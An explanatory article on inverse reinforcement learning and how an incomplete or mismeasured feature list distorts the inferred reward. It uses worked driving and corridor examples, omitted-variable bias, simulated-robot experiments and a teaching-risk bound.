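# Reward feature misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning

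## How inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a numerical score for how good each situation is, and computes behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL instead starts with a record of behaviour, such as a person driving, and computes a reward that would account for it. Engineers use IRL for tasks that people can perform but cannot easily put into a formula, and researchers use it to model what people and animals want.

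In many IRL methods, a designer first lists measurable quantities, or features, that the reward may depend on, such as speed or the distance to the next car. The method then fits a numerical weight to each feature. Reward feature misspecification occurs when no choice of weights can reproduce what the agent cares about, because a relevant quantity is missing from the list or measured wrongly. The method still returns weights in this case, but it attributes the behaviour to the features on the list.

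### A driver as a decision process

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a small highway simulator that contains all the parts inverse reinforcement learning needs. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the surrounding traffic, so the driver must sometimes leave the road to avoid a crash. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here which of three lanes or two verges the car occupies and how far away the closest car in that lane is. An *action* is one of five steering choices, one for each lane and verge. The *reward* R(s) scores each state. A Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, combines these states, actions and rewards with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A *policy*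 is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, and a *demonstration* is a recorded run of someone driving.

The driver acts on the true reward, which IRL never observes. The reward that IRL computes from the demonstrations is called the recovered reward.

Abbeel and Ng take the true reward to be a weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

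Each φᵢ(s) is a reward feature, for example a 1 if the car is in the right lane and a 0 otherwise. Each wᵢ is a feature weight, which sets how much that feature counts and in which direction. The value of a policy π is the discounted reward it collects on average over time, and because the weights never change they come out of the sum:

value of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every set of weights, even if they behave differently.

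In Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment, one demonstrated driving style, "nice", put avoiding collisions first and then preferred the right lane. In two minutes of driving, sampled ten times a second, the car spent 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle, 13% in the left and 7% on the right verge, with no collisions. The fitted weights were −0.077 for a collision, +0.032 for the right lane, about +0.008 for each of the other lanes, and negative for both verges. Abbeel and Ng report six of their fifteen features. Multiplying those six weights by the driver's feature averages gives a total of 0.0214, and the policy that the algorithm learned has the same total. For a "nasty" driver whose goal was to hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234.

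### From optimal behaviour to matched features

The first algorithms came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who began by characterising every reward under which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal when no departure from it pays. In each state, the future that follows the demonstrated action a₁ must be worth at least as much, on average, as the future that follows any other action a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition from the Bellman equations, which express the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. In matrix form it reads:

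(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

Here R lists the reward of every state, P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, and (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of every state when the agent follows the policy. But R = 0 satisfies all of these inequalities, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell therefore posed the choice among solutions as an optimisation problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Their objective favours rewards that put a wide gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next best one, and it penalises large rewards, so most states end up with zero reward.

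Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the right reward and aimed at performance. Suppose a learned policy has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for any true weights w* whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

|w*·μ(learned) − w*·μ(expert)| ≤ ε

This holds even when w* is unknown to the learner. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights found at each step need not be the expert's.

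### Allowing for imperfect choices

People do not drive optimally, and a method that expects them to will struggle with real recordings. Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent's reward produces its actions, and the later methods replaced perfect choice with noisy choice. (An error in this assumption can distort the recovered reward even when the feature list is right.)

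In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each observed action as evidence about the reward. Write Q*(s, a) for the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Their model makes the probability of choosing a proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). Researchers call an agent of this kind Boltzmann-rational. The parameter α expresses confidence in the agent's competence. If one action is worth 1 more than the only alternative, an agent with α = 1 takes it 73% of the time, and one with α = 5 more than 99% of the time. With α = 0 the agent tosses a coin. Bayes' rule then turns a prior belief P(R) about rewards into a posterior:

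P(R | observations) ∝ exp(α Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) · P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir's method assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, which suits a problem where several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. They give the example of an agent whose preferred action leads to three states with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the agent might be trying to reach any of them. They also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. When the optimal policy is fully specified, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior that expects most states to have rewards near zero.

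Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the noise from single actions to whole paths. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds no further preference among paths. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

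P(path) = exp(w·f_path) / Z(w)

where f_path holds the feature totals along the path and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is w·f̃ − log Z(w), with f̃ the average feature totals observed, and its gradient is simple:

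gradient = f̃ − Σ P(path)·f_path = observed features − expected features

Suppose taxi drivers cover 60% of their miles on motorways while the current weights predict 45%. The gradient for the weight on motorway miles is then positive, so the next step raises that weight. The fit stops when the predicted average equals the observed average for every listed feature. Gradient steps lead to the best available fit because, in this setting, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum.

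The two kinds of noise give different predictions. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn, the path model gives each route a probability of one third, while the action-level model gives the lone route a half and the other two a quarter each. The action-level probabilities therefore depend on where the routes branch, even though the driver has no preference among them. Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, against 77.3% for the action-level model and 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route. Variants of these assumptions are still widely used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the most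 common behavioural models in the field as optimality, Boltzmann-rationality and causal entropy maximisation, a version of the maximum-entropy idea for uncertain outcomes.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning can fit the wrong weights even when the features can express the true reward exactly. In one of Abbeel and Ng's driving demonstrations, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. Their features can express this goal as a reward of 1 for the middle lane and 0 for everything else. The fitted weights were instead +0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left, −0.51 for the right and +0.01 for a collision. Taken literally, these weights mean that the driver dislikes the right lane almost twice as much as the left and slightly favours collisions. The car never left the middle lane, so the demonstration gave no evidence of how the driver would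 rank the other two.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight changes no choice. Adding the same amount to all five lane and verge weights also changes none, because the car is always in exactly one of those places, so every state's reward rises equally. Potential shaping is harmless too. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a whole trip the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. An example is a bonus for approaching the exit with a matching penalty for moving away from it. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by positive scaling, by potential shaping, or by moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and the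 learner knows the agent's whole policy and the parameters of the model, the recovered reward ranks every policy as the true reward does.

That ranking applies to one environment, and a reward that gives the right ranking there can give the wrong one in another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents whose choices are noisy in the maximum-entropy sense. It shows that demonstrations by such agents with the same reward, under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, determine that reward up to a constant.

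That remedy does not fix feature misspecification. In the cases above, the true reward is one of the candidates, and the learner's difficulty is identifying it. When the feature list is wrong, the true reward is not among the candidates, because no weighting of the features equals it, even after allowing for every harmless change. More demonstrations from the same driver then only make the learner more confident in some other reward.

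### Imitating a driver and understanding one

How much a wrong reward matters depends on its intended use. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, which aims to reproduce an expert's behaviour, from preference elicitation, which aims to find out what the agent wants. An engineer who wants a car to drive like the "nice" demonstrator can accept odd reward weights as long as the car drives that way. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to imitation, but it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features and that the learned policy runs in the environment where it was learned.

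The other use of IRL is to learn the preferences themselves, so a wrong reward is itself a failure. Arora and Doshi's (2021) survey gives the example of learning from recorded trajectories how a typical driver weighs safety against speed when another car joins from an entry ramp. A planner that relies on those preferences needs them to hold for merges that are not in the recordings. Writing on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans consider a more ambitious proposal, which they associate most with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that AI systems could learn human values through IRL. They describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, which makes it nearly perfect for imitation but useless as an account of what the person wants.

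Ramachandran and Amir show that a learner minimises its expected loss from acting by following the best policy for the average of all the candidate rewards, weighted by their probability. In their example with three possible destinations, that average gives some value to all three and may not match any of the candidate rewards.

### Why designers write the features by hand

A designer could avoid choosing features altogether. As Abbeel and Ng point out, a separate feature for every combination of state and action can express any reward over them. The price is data. The number of demonstrations that suffices for their guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

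m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

so doubling the number of features k slightly more than doubles it. They also tested the point on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of which only a few carried any reward. When they told the algorithm which regions those were, it needed fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance. The highway styles took two minutes of driving each. Neural networks can now learn rewards without a hand-written list, but a short list still makes small datasets go further.

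Describing routes by their features also gives weights that an engineer can read and object to individually. The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 road segments, but Ziebart and colleagues described any route through it with 22 counts, which covered miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by type. They could then express what the drivers seemed to dislike in seconds, with one value for a hard left turn, another for a mile of local road, and 1.4 seconds for each extra segment.

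Even weights that are easy to interpret can misrepresent drivers' goals if the feature list omits something the drivers care about. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other costs, but their 22 feature counts include neither safety nor stress. If drivers avoided a junction because it frightened them, the fitted model could only account for this as a cost of turning left.

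## How a wrong feature list changes the inferred goal

A wrong feature list can distort the inferred weights in different ways, depending on what is wrong with the list. For example, a driver's fear of certain junctions can appear in the fitted weights as a penalty on left turns.

| Error in the list | Example | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted feature | The list has delay but nothing about cyclists | Features that vary with the missing one absorb part of its weight |
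| Stand-in feature | The list has street width, and cyclists mostly ride on narrow streets | Street width gets a weight although the driver does not care about it |
| Wrong functional form | The driver likes 50 km/h, but the reward can only rise or fall steadily with speed | The weight fits the recorded speeds and misleads outside them |
| Wrong scale or cut-off | The list counts cyclists within 10 metres, and the driver reacts at 20 | Cyclists beyond the cut-off distort the other weights |
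| Redundant features | The list has cyclists and street width, which always coincide | The data fix only the total of the two weights |
| Badly measured feature | A camera misses some cyclists and reports others that are not there | The weight shrinks towards zero, and other weights shift |

Redundant features are the mildest of these errors, because the list can still express the true reward. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe several of the others with one matrix. The driver's reward depends on the features φ(s), while the learner observes Aφ(s), where the matrix A can drop features, rescale them or mix them. Their example is a self-driving car that has only cameras and distance sensors and learns from a human who judges the road in richer terms. (They call the length of the part of the driver's unit-length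 weight vector that A erases the teaching risk.)

### A driver who slows for cyclists

These errors are easy to calculate in an invented example where a driver repeatedly chooses between keeping speed and slowing down. Slowing down gives him a reward of −1, for one second of delay. Keeping speed gives him −3 if he passes a cyclist and 0 if the road is clear. A cyclist is present in half of the cases. The true weights are therefore −1 per second of delay and −3 per cyclist passed at speed.

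The driver is Boltzmann-rational, so his chance of slowing depends on the difference in reward between slowing and keeping speed. With a cyclist present, the reward for slowing is 2 higher, so he slows in 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 88% of cases. On a clear road it is 1 lower, so he slows in 1/(1 + e) = 27% of cases.

Now suppose that the learner's only feature is delay. Cases with and without a cyclist look identical to this learner, which observes that the driver slows 57.5% of the time. Only one weight makes a Boltzmann-rational driver do that:

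ln(0.575 / 0.425) = +0.30 per second

The recovered reward describes a driver who likes being delayed. A car that maximised it would slow down on every street, including empty ones.

Even if the driver's preferences stay the same, the inferred delay weight changes with how often cyclists appear. If they appeared in only 10% of cases, the weight would be −0.71, which has the right sign but understates his dislike of delay. The weight becomes positive once cyclists appear in more than about 38% of cases, and it reaches +1.51 at 90%.

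### Where the missing weight goes

The maximum-entropy fit stops when the predicted and observed averages of every listed feature are equal. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the version for uncertain outcomes stops under the same condition. A short derivation from this condition shows why a wrong feature list changes the inferred goal and when to expect it.

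Let φ be the listed features, with true weights w, and let ψ be an omitted feature with true weight v. Write E(w, v) for the average of the listed features when the agent acts on those weights. The learner has to set v to 0, so it looks for weights ŵ that satisfy

E(ŵ, 0) = E(w, v)

In the maximum-entropy model, a small increase in one feature's weight changes the average of another feature by that increase times the covariance of the two. A higher weight makes paths rich in the first feature more likely, and those paths bring with them whatever tends to accompany it. If v is small, then

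E(w, v) ≈ E(w, 0) + Cov(φ,ψ)v

E(ŵ, 0) ≈ E(w, 0) + Cov(φ,φ)(ŵ − w)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

ŵ ≈ w + Cov(φ,φ)⁻¹Cov(φ,ψ)v

The covariances are computed across the options available to the agent in each situation, then averaged over situations. The factor multiplying v equals the coefficients from a regression of the omitted feature on the listed ones. The inferred weights on the listed features therefore shift to account for the part of the omitted feature that the listed ones can predict, and the shift is proportional to v, the agent's weight on the omitted feature.

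In the cyclist example, φ is the delay and ψ is 1 when the driver passes a cyclist at speed. When a cyclist is present, slowing adds a second of delay and removes the fast pass, so the two features move in exactly opposite directions. On a clear road ψ is always 0. Averaged over the two kinds of case, a second of delay goes with half a fast pass fewer, and the factor is −½. The formula gives

ŵ ≈ −1 + (−½)(−3) = +0.5

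The exact answer was +0.30. The approximation gets the sign right and overshoots, because a weight of −3 is not small.

Statisticians know a close relative of this result. In *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, Peng Ding compares a long regression with a short one that leaves out some of the variables:

short coefficient = long coefficient + δ × coefficient of the omitted variable

where δ comes from regressing the omitted variable on the included one. Statisticians call this Cochran's formula, and economists call the extra term omitted-variable bias. It can reverse the sign of a coefficient, which is a form of Simpson's paradox. In Ding's simulated example, two quantities rise together within each of two groups, yet one falls as the other rises when he pools the groups. The driver fits this pattern. He dislikes delay when a cyclist is there and he dislikes it when the road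 is clear, and he appears to like it only when the learner pools the two.

Economists meet the same problem when they study what people buy. Their standard logit model is the Boltzmann-rational model with a weighted sum of an option's attributes as the reward. *Bundle Choice Model with Endogenous Regressors* (2024) gives price as the classic case, because price varies with product characteristics that the analyst does not observe. If better drinks cost more and the data do not record quality, shoppers will seem to mind high prices less than they do. *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi, 2018) explains that the model adds a random term for whatever the analyst cannot capture about the choice. The standard version assumes that this term is independent across options and people. Leaving a cyclist out of the features breaks this assumption,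 because the cyclist makes slowing more attractive to every driver who meets them.

The comparison with regression is limited because omitted variables affect linear and logistic models differently. In a linear regression, omitting a variable does not bias the coefficient of a variable it is unrelated to. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) explains that in a logistic model, leaving out a relevant patient characteristic biases the estimated treatment effect even when the trial assigns treatment at random. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) reports a result by Neuhaus that this bias grows with the variance of the omitted characteristic and the size of its coefficient.

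Boltzmann-rational choice between two actions is a logistic model, so IRL has the same problem. Suppose that there are no cyclists, but half of the driver's passengers are nervous, which makes slowing worth 3 more to him, and half are in a hurry, which makes it worth 3 less. He slows in 88% of the trips with nervous passengers and 2% of the others, or 45% overall. A learner with only the delay feature infers a weight of −0.20, which is a fifth of the true weight, so he appears almost indifferent between the two options. The first-order formula predicts no bias here because the effects of the two groups cancel out.

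### When another feature takes the blame

Suppose the designer still omits the cyclist feature but adds "keeps speed on a narrow street" to the list. The driver does not care about street width. But if every narrow street in the recorded data has a cyclist and no wide street does, the new feature always takes the same value as the missing one. The fit then assigns weights of −1 to delay and −3 to keeping speed on a narrow street, and it predicts each recorded choice as well as the true reward does.

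The two rewards predict different behavior when a cyclist rides on a wide street. The recovered reward does not distinguish this situation from an ordinary clear road, so it predicts that the driver slows in 27% of cases, when he actually slows in 88%. The learner could not have detected this error from the recordings.

Real correlations are rarely perfect. Suppose that 90% of cyclists ride on narrow streets and 90% of clear roads are wide. The inferred weights become −0.71 for delay and −2.22 for keeping speed on a narrow street. The first-order formula gives −0.70 and −2.40. The narrow-street feature now takes on most of the cyclist's weight, and the remainder makes the inferred penalty for delay too small.

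In the video game CoinRun, a well-known example from reinforcement learning, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right can stand in for getting the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents trained on the game can confuse the two. Those agents learned the wrong goal even though they received the correct reward during training. A reward learner has less information, because it must also infer the reward.

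Listing both cyclists and street width helps only if the two sometimes vary separately in the recordings. If they always coincide, the matrix Cov(φ,φ) has no inverse, and any two weights that add up to −3 fit the data perfectly, such as −3 and 0, −1.5 and −1.5, or +2 and −5. A method that penalizes large weights would split the total evenly. The resulting reward predicts that the driver slows for a cyclist on a wide street in 62% of cases, which is closer than 27% to the true figure of 88% but still well below it.

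### The right quantity, measured wrongly

Sometimes the designer lists the quantity that the driver does care about and the measurement is poor. In linear regression, random error in an explanatory variable pulls its coefficient towards zero. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives the standard formula:

estimated slope = true slope × Var(X*) / (Var(X*) + Var(error))

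Here X* is the true quantity, and the error must be unrelated to it. If the error varies as much as X*, the estimated slope is half the true one.

A camera that detects cyclists makes yes-or-no errors, which do not fit that formula exactly but have a similar effect. Suppose the camera is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not a cyclist is there. The learner then gets weights of −0.71 and −2.22, as it did with street width, because any feature that agrees with the presence of a cyclist 90% of the time has the same effect on the fit, whatever it measures. An engineer cannot tell from the weights whether the driver is responding to street width or the camera is detecting cyclists unreliably.

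A cut-off in the wrong place distorts the inferred goal more than a faulty camera does. Suppose that the feature counts only cyclists within 10 metres, that half of the cyclists are farther away, and that the driver reacts to all of them. The learner treats roads with only distant cyclists as clear, so the driver seems to slow there for no reason. The fitted weights are −0.11 for delay and −2.11 for passing a cyclist at speed. The weight for passing is fairly close to the true value, but the ratio between the weights is far too high. It implies that the driver would accept about 19 seconds of delay to avoid one fast pass, when the real figure is 3. With the faulty camera, the ratio stays close to 3 because both weights shrink by similar proportions.

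Changing a feature's units is harmless by comparison. If the designer records delay in minutes instead of seconds, the fitted weight is 60 times larger and the reward is the same. The choice of unit matters only if the method penalises large weights.

An error in functional form is harder to notice, because the right quantity is still on the feature list. Suppose a driver wants to travel at 50 km/h, but traffic usually holds him below that. He speeds up when traffic allows, so a reward that is linear in speed gets a positive weight. This reward predicts his behaviour in traffic well, but on an empty road it is highest at the car's top speed rather than at 50 km/h. Sifringer and colleagues point out that an attribute's influence is unlikely to be precisely linear, and they cite earlier studies in which assuming the wrong form severely biased the estimated weights.

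### How a wrong reward passes its tests

A wrong feature list can show up as poor predictions when it omits a feature. A common measure of prediction quality is the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the driver actually made. Log loss is measured in nats, and lower is better.

| Features in the learner's list | Log loss (nats per choice) |
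|---|---|
| Delay and cyclists (the true model) | 0.47 |
| Delay and street width, always matching cyclists | 0.47 |
| Delay and street width, matching in 90% of cases | 0.55 |
| Delay and cyclists within the cut-off only | 0.61 |
| Delay only | 0.68 |
| None (a coin toss) | 0.69 |

The learner with only the delay feature barely beats a coin toss, which suggests a problem but does not prove that its feature list is wrong. The designer does not know that a loss of 0.47 is achievable, and a careless driver would produce a high loss even with a perfect list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method based on the idea that when a feature is missing, every available explanation fits poorly. The paper also describes the method's main weakness, which is that the listed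 features sometimes explain a person's input fairly well anyway, and the robot then treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise.

The more closely a stand-in feature matches the true one, the harder it is to detect the mistake from the loss. At 90% agreement the loss is 0.55, a large improvement on 0.68, and a designer could easily take that as evidence that drivers care about street width. At perfect agreement the loss doesn't reveal the mistake at all. When a right and a wrong reward predict almost equally well, as in the boring-task example from Steinhardt and Evans, a small flaw elsewhere in the model can make the wrong one fit better.

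*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in simulated robots. The learner received pairs of robot movements instead of demonstrations, each labelled with the movement that scored higher on the true reward, and it fitted a neural network with the same exponential choice rule. This problem is related to IRL but easier in one respect, because the learner also sees bad behaviour marked as bad. Tien and colleagues gave it 52,326 labelled pairs and all the information it needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one robot on the recovered reward and compared it with another trained on the true reward.

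| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, recovered reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast-turning joints happened to be slightly associated with high reward in the training movements, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. That was enough to make spinning score highly, because the robot could spin far faster than anything in the training data. Under the recovered reward, this policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the robot's training. When the researchers removed the joint angles and speeds that the true reward did not use, the robot did much better, though accuracy on new pairs rose only slightly.

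The feeding robot failed because its learned reward used distance to the mouth in the wrong functional form. Most training movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the absolute distance. The network learned the signed version, which rates a spoon behind the patient's head above one at the mouth. Removing irrelevant features did not help, because the true reward did depend on distance to the mouth.

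Tien and colleagues also tested an omitted feature directly, by hiding the food from the reward learner in the feeding task. Success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward learner needed the hidden information, to infer what the task was. Without it, the reward network put too much weight on distance to the mouth and gave weight to a joint angle and two motor commands that had no bearing on the true reward, much as the first-order formula predicts.

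These experiments are simulations with artificial labels, and neural networks can pick up combinations of features that a short hand-written list would not contain. A short list has fewer features that could correlate with the reward by accident, but it is more likely to omit one that matters. In the scratching task, the network had every low-level quantity it needed but failed to combine them into a feature representing a successful scratch. When the researchers supplied a "scratched" feature directly, performance improved drastically. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* later treated learning a reward from such accidental correlations, which it calls reward confusion, as an unsolved problem.

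### More of the same data

Collecting more recordings reduces random error in the weights, but the driver still seems to like delay because the feature list is wrong. With 1,000 recorded choices, a 95% confidence interval for the delay weight runs from about +0.18 to +0.43. With 10,000, it narrows to between +0.26 and +0.34. The true value, −1, is far outside both intervals.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the maximum-entropy fit as a projection. From the behaviours that the listed features can produce, the fit selects the one closest to the data. If those features cannot express the true reward, even unlimited data lead only to the nearest point within that set. More data do not remove the omitted-variable term from the regression formula either. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), another textbook by Ding, states the formula for both a finite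 sample and a whole population, and the term appears in both. For choice models, *A Data Fusion Approach for Ride-sourcing Demand Estimation* (2022) states that ignoring a link between an attribute and the unobserved part of the choice makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning that they do not converge to the true values as the sample grows.

Tien and colleagues found something similar with their robots. The robot still failed at the scratching task when they enlarged the dataset and the network. In an experiment with noisy labels, some rewards that correctly predicted 99.5% of validation pairs led to worse behaviour than rewards that were trained on less data and correctly predicted 98.5%.

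Economists can partly correct for quality they cannot observe by using an instrument, which is something that affects the price but has no other connection with how much buyers want the product, such as a change in a supplier's costs. They first use the instrument to predict prices, then add the unexplained part of the price to the choice model as a substitute for the unobserved quality. In the driving example, an instrument would have to change how much the driver loses by slowing down, for reasons unconnected with cyclists. Even with such an instrument, the designer would need to suspect that a feature was missing.

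Recordings from different roads can show that a feature is a stand-in, but they cannot supply the missing feature. Suppose the learner gave street width a weight of −3 in a town where all cyclists rode on narrow streets. The same driver then moves to a town where a cyclist is present in half of the cases on narrow streets and half of those on wide streets. A new fit gives street width a weight of 0, the weight on delay returns to +0.30, and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.68. The designer can now see that street width never mattered to the driver, but no set of weights can express the driver's concern for cyclists until the list includes a feature for them.

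## A bound on the damage from missing features

A missing feature does little harm if it has little weight in the true reward. Value loss measures this harm as the true reward an agent gives up by acting on the recovered reward instead of the true one. Haug and colleagues proved an upper bound on this loss for a learner that matches a teacher's feature expectations but has an incomplete or distorted set of features.

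### The part of the reward that the learner cannot register

The learner knows how the environment works but, as before, observes Aφ(s) instead of the teacher's features φ(s). The true weight vector w* for the teacher's features has length 1. The kernel of the matrix A is the set of all feature changes that A maps to zero, which the learner therefore cannot observe. If A drops the third of three features, the kernel contains every change in the third feature alone. If A keeps only the sum of two features, the kernel contains every change in which one rises by as much as the other falls.

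Any weight vector splits into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The projection of w* onto the kernel is the part inside, and the teaching risk ρ is its length:

ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w*·v, over all v in the kernel with length at most 1

A risk of 0 means the learner's features can express the true reward exactly, and a risk of 1 means they capture nothing that the true reward depends on. When A drops some features and leaves the others unchanged, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the dropped features.

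Suppose the learner matches the teacher on everything it can observe, so that Aμ(π_L) = Aμ(π_T). Any difference between the two policies' feature expectations then lies in the kernel of A, and the gap in true reward is at most ρ times the length of that difference.

### The theorem and its proof

Real learners match the demonstrations only approximately, and Theorem 1 allows for this. If ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε, then

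|w*·μ(π_T) − w*·μ(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π)

The diameter, diam μ(Π), is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, so it measures how differently an agent can behave in this environment. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A multiplies the length of a vector perpendicular to its kernel. If A shrinks one feature to a tenth of its true size, a mismatch of 0.01 in the learner's features can correspond to a mismatch of 0.1 in the teacher's.

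The proof splits the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a part orthogonal to the kernel of A and a part in the kernel. The first part is shorter than ε/σ(A), since otherwise the policies would differ by at least ε in the learner's features. Because w* has length 1, this part changes the true reward by less than ε/σ(A). The part in the kernel is no longer than the diameter, and only the component of w* in the kernel, which has length ρ, acts on it, so it changes the true reward by at most ρ times the diameter. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

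Better optimisation and more demonstrations can reduce ε, but they do not change the second term. If the learner has all of the teacher's features, unmixed and at their true scale, then ρ = 0 and σ(A) = 1, and the bound is just ε. This is Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches.

### A corridor with five cells

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. From left to right, the cells have weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Scaling w* to length 1 changes these to −0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32 and 0.63. Under the best policy, the agent moves right and then alternates between the last two cells.

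A learner whose only feature marks the middle cell has a teaching risk of 1, because the true weight on that cell is 0. The mirror image of the best policy heads left and alternates between the two worst cells. The learner cannot tell these two policies apart, because both visit the middle cell equally often. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is worth 3.92 and its mirror image −3.92. The gap of 7.85 is close to the theorem's limit of 8.30.

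The risk falls as the learner gains features for more cells. The table assumes the same discount factor and a learner that exactly matches the best policy on the features it has.

| Cells the learner can register | Teaching risk | Limit on the loss | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 8.30 | 7.85 |
| Middle and right end | 0.77 | 6.43 | 0 |
| Middle and both ends | 0.45 | 3.71 | 0 |
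| All but one of the inner cells | 0.32 | 2.62 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding one feature removes the whole loss in this case, because no other policy visits the right-hand end as often as the best one does. The theorem's bound is still 6.43 with that feature included, partly because it has to hold for every policy the teacher might demonstrate.

The fourth row shows a different weakness, since the formula gives a teaching risk of 0.32 even though the learner can express a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Every policy makes the same discounted total of visits, so a learner that can count visits to four cells can work out the visits to the fifth. Subtracting the missing cell's reward from every cell's reward also sets the missing cell's reward to zero without changing the ranking, so the learner can express the resulting reward with the other four cells alone.

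The corridor also shows that demonstrating the best policy can be bad teaching. If the teacher of the middle-cell learner instead demonstrates a moderate policy, which goes to the middle and then alternates between that cell and the one to its right, the learner may again end up with the mirror image. But the demonstrated policy is worth 1.32 and its mirror image −1.32, so the worst outcome is much better than before. This argument depends on judging demonstrations by their worst case. If the learner were equally likely to pick either policy of a pair, both demonstrations would lead to an average of 0.

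### When good behaviour looks bad

IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator acts well, but a missing feature can make a good demonstrator look incompetent. In the corridor, the best policy makes 0.54 discounted visits to the middle cell on average, while other policies range from 0.20 to 4.65. Whether the middle-cell learner assumes that the middle is good or bad, the demonstrator looks suboptimal, because some policies visit the middle more often and others less often.

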